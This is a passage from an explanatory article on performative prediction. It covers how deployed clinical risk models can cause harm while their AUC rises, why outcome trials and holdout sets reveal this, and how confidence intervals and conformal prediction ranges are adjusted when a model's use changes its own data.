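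| | Everyone treated | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survivors out of 200 | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Using the model causes 20 deaths. It also raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. If the hospital had originally treated nobody and then used the model to treat the patients with the worst prospects, using the model would save 20 lives and lower the AUC from 0.71 to 0.60.

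Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting. One feature divides patients into two groups whose relative sizes stay constant, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy uses the model to treat only one group. The new policy harms patients if it withdraws a helpful treatment from a group or gives a group a harmful one. If the hospital treats patients with good prospects and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

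Only one group's care changes, so a wider gap between the groups means either that patients with good prospects are doing better or that patients with poor prospects are doing worse. A change in the AUC is therefore informative only to someone who knows which group's treatment changed:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
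| No one | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with poor prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with poor prospects | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases, and models could do harm while the AUC rose even when treatment effects weren't extreme. But few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and real models use many features. The researchers recommend using the table to work out afterwards whether a model did harm, not to approve a new one.

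Checking calibration after deployment would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But the check would also count against a model that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any group's outcomes. Treatment either stayed the same or changed only for groups in which it has no effect. With many features, good calibration could also hide that some patients benefit while others with the same score are harmed.

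### Outcomes with and without the policy

The relevant comparison is between patients' outcomes with and without the policy. A *cluster-randomised trial* makes this comparison by giving the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and withholding it from others. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive where doctors used the model and 50% where they didn't. This difference would reveal the harm regardless of any change in the AUC. Breaking the results down by tumour type would also show which patients were harmed.

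If patients' outcomes were independent, about 390 patients in each arm would be enough to detect a difference of this size 80% of the time. A cluster trial needs more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

Comparing patient outcomes at one hospital before and after it adopts a model is easier but much less reliable, because a new drug introduced in the same year could hide harm caused by the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in 2025 that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mainly on predictive performance.

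Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A holdout set of unscored patients allows a smaller comparison to continue for as long as the model is in use. Those patients are also the right ones for checking the model's accuracy.

### Confidence intervals for a model that shapes its data

A confidence interval for a refitted score accounts for sampling error, but not for how outcomes will change once the new score is in use. In the hospital example, suppose an analyst refits the score to 10,000 patients treated under the original score of 50%. The new score will be close to 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 31%. The interval is valid for the complication rate under the original score, but it excludes the stable score of 35.7%, which further retraining would approach. Data from more patients treated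 under the original score would only narrow the interval around 30%.

Retraining repeatedly brings the estimate closer to the stable model but adds another source of error. If chance makes one round's score slightly too high, doctors treat more patients in the next round, so the next score inherits part of the mistake. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived confidence intervals that include this inherited error. For a single score, their formula becomes

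variance after this round = slope² × variance after the last round + new sampling variance,

where the slope is the change in the next score for each unit of change in the current one. With the hospital's slope of −0.4, inherited errors eventually add about 19% to the variance. A slope of 0.9 would multiply it by more than five.

They tested the method on a simulated lender whose high interest rates drive away safe borrowers. With strong feedback, a 95% interval from a single round of fitting contained the stable model in only 4.4% of 10,000 simulations. After 20 rounds, an interval that ignored inherited errors contained it 92.1% of the time, and the researchers' interval, which corrected for them, contained it 96.6% of the time. With weak feedback, retraining still mattered, but correcting for inherited errors made almost no difference. The same was true in a test where a router learned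 whether to send questions to a language model's fast or slow mode.

The method has to estimate how strongly each model affects the next. If the developers don't already know how the data distribution responds to the model, they have to deploy slightly altered versions of it, which serves much the same purpose as the noise test.

Gao and colleagues guarantee that, with enough data in each round, a 95% interval has about a 95% chance of containing the model that the same number of retrainings would produce with unlimited data. To cover the stable model, they widen the interval by an upper bound on the remaining distance to it. That requires feedback weak enough for retraining to settle. The data must also respond smoothly to the model, which rules out strict treatment thresholds. The interval describes uncertainty about the model's parameters and doesn't give a range for an individual patient's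 outcome.

### Prediction ranges under feedback

*Conformal prediction* gives a range for each case. Suppose 90% of a navigation app's forecasts for 1,000 recorded journeys were off by less than 4 minutes. The app can then forecast "20 minutes, give or take 4", and the actual time should fall within that range about 90% of the time. This percentage is called the range's *coverage*. The method works with any predictor, but new journeys have to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the app's own forecasts crowd a road, the new journeys no longer come from that distribution.

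Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, therefore have the developer retrain until the predictor is close to stable, deploy it, and set the width of the ranges from a fresh sample. If the aim is 90% coverage, they guarantee at least

90% − *L* × *ε*

on the data that the stable predictor would produce. Here *ε* is the deployed predictor's distance from the stable one. *L* is the sensitivity of the data, measured as the most that any event's probability can change for each unit of change in the predictor. If *L* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

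If the range is calibrated on fresh data produced by the deployed predictor, the ordinary 90% guarantee holds however strong the feedback is, because the calibration sample and the new cases come from the same distribution. This assumes that the system has settled, that nothing else is changing the data, and that people respond to the forecast but not to the width of the range.

Guaranteeing coverage for the stable predictor is harder. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when *L* is 1 or more, any method that guarantees coverage from a limited sample will sometimes give a useless range that includes every possible outcome. When *L* is below 1, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², which is 4 times the usual amount when *L* is 0.5 and 100 times when it is 0.9. These are worst-case results, and a particular system may be much easier.

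Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran an experiment with real credit records and simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ranges based on historical data fell well below 90%. Ranges from the new method kept their coverage close to 90% but had to be considerably wider.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. A method could cover 95% of outcomes for nine-tenths of the population and 45% for the remaining tenth, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee is also less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. If a patient has a 36% risk of a complication, a set with 90% coverage for similar patients will usually have to include both "complication" and "no complication".
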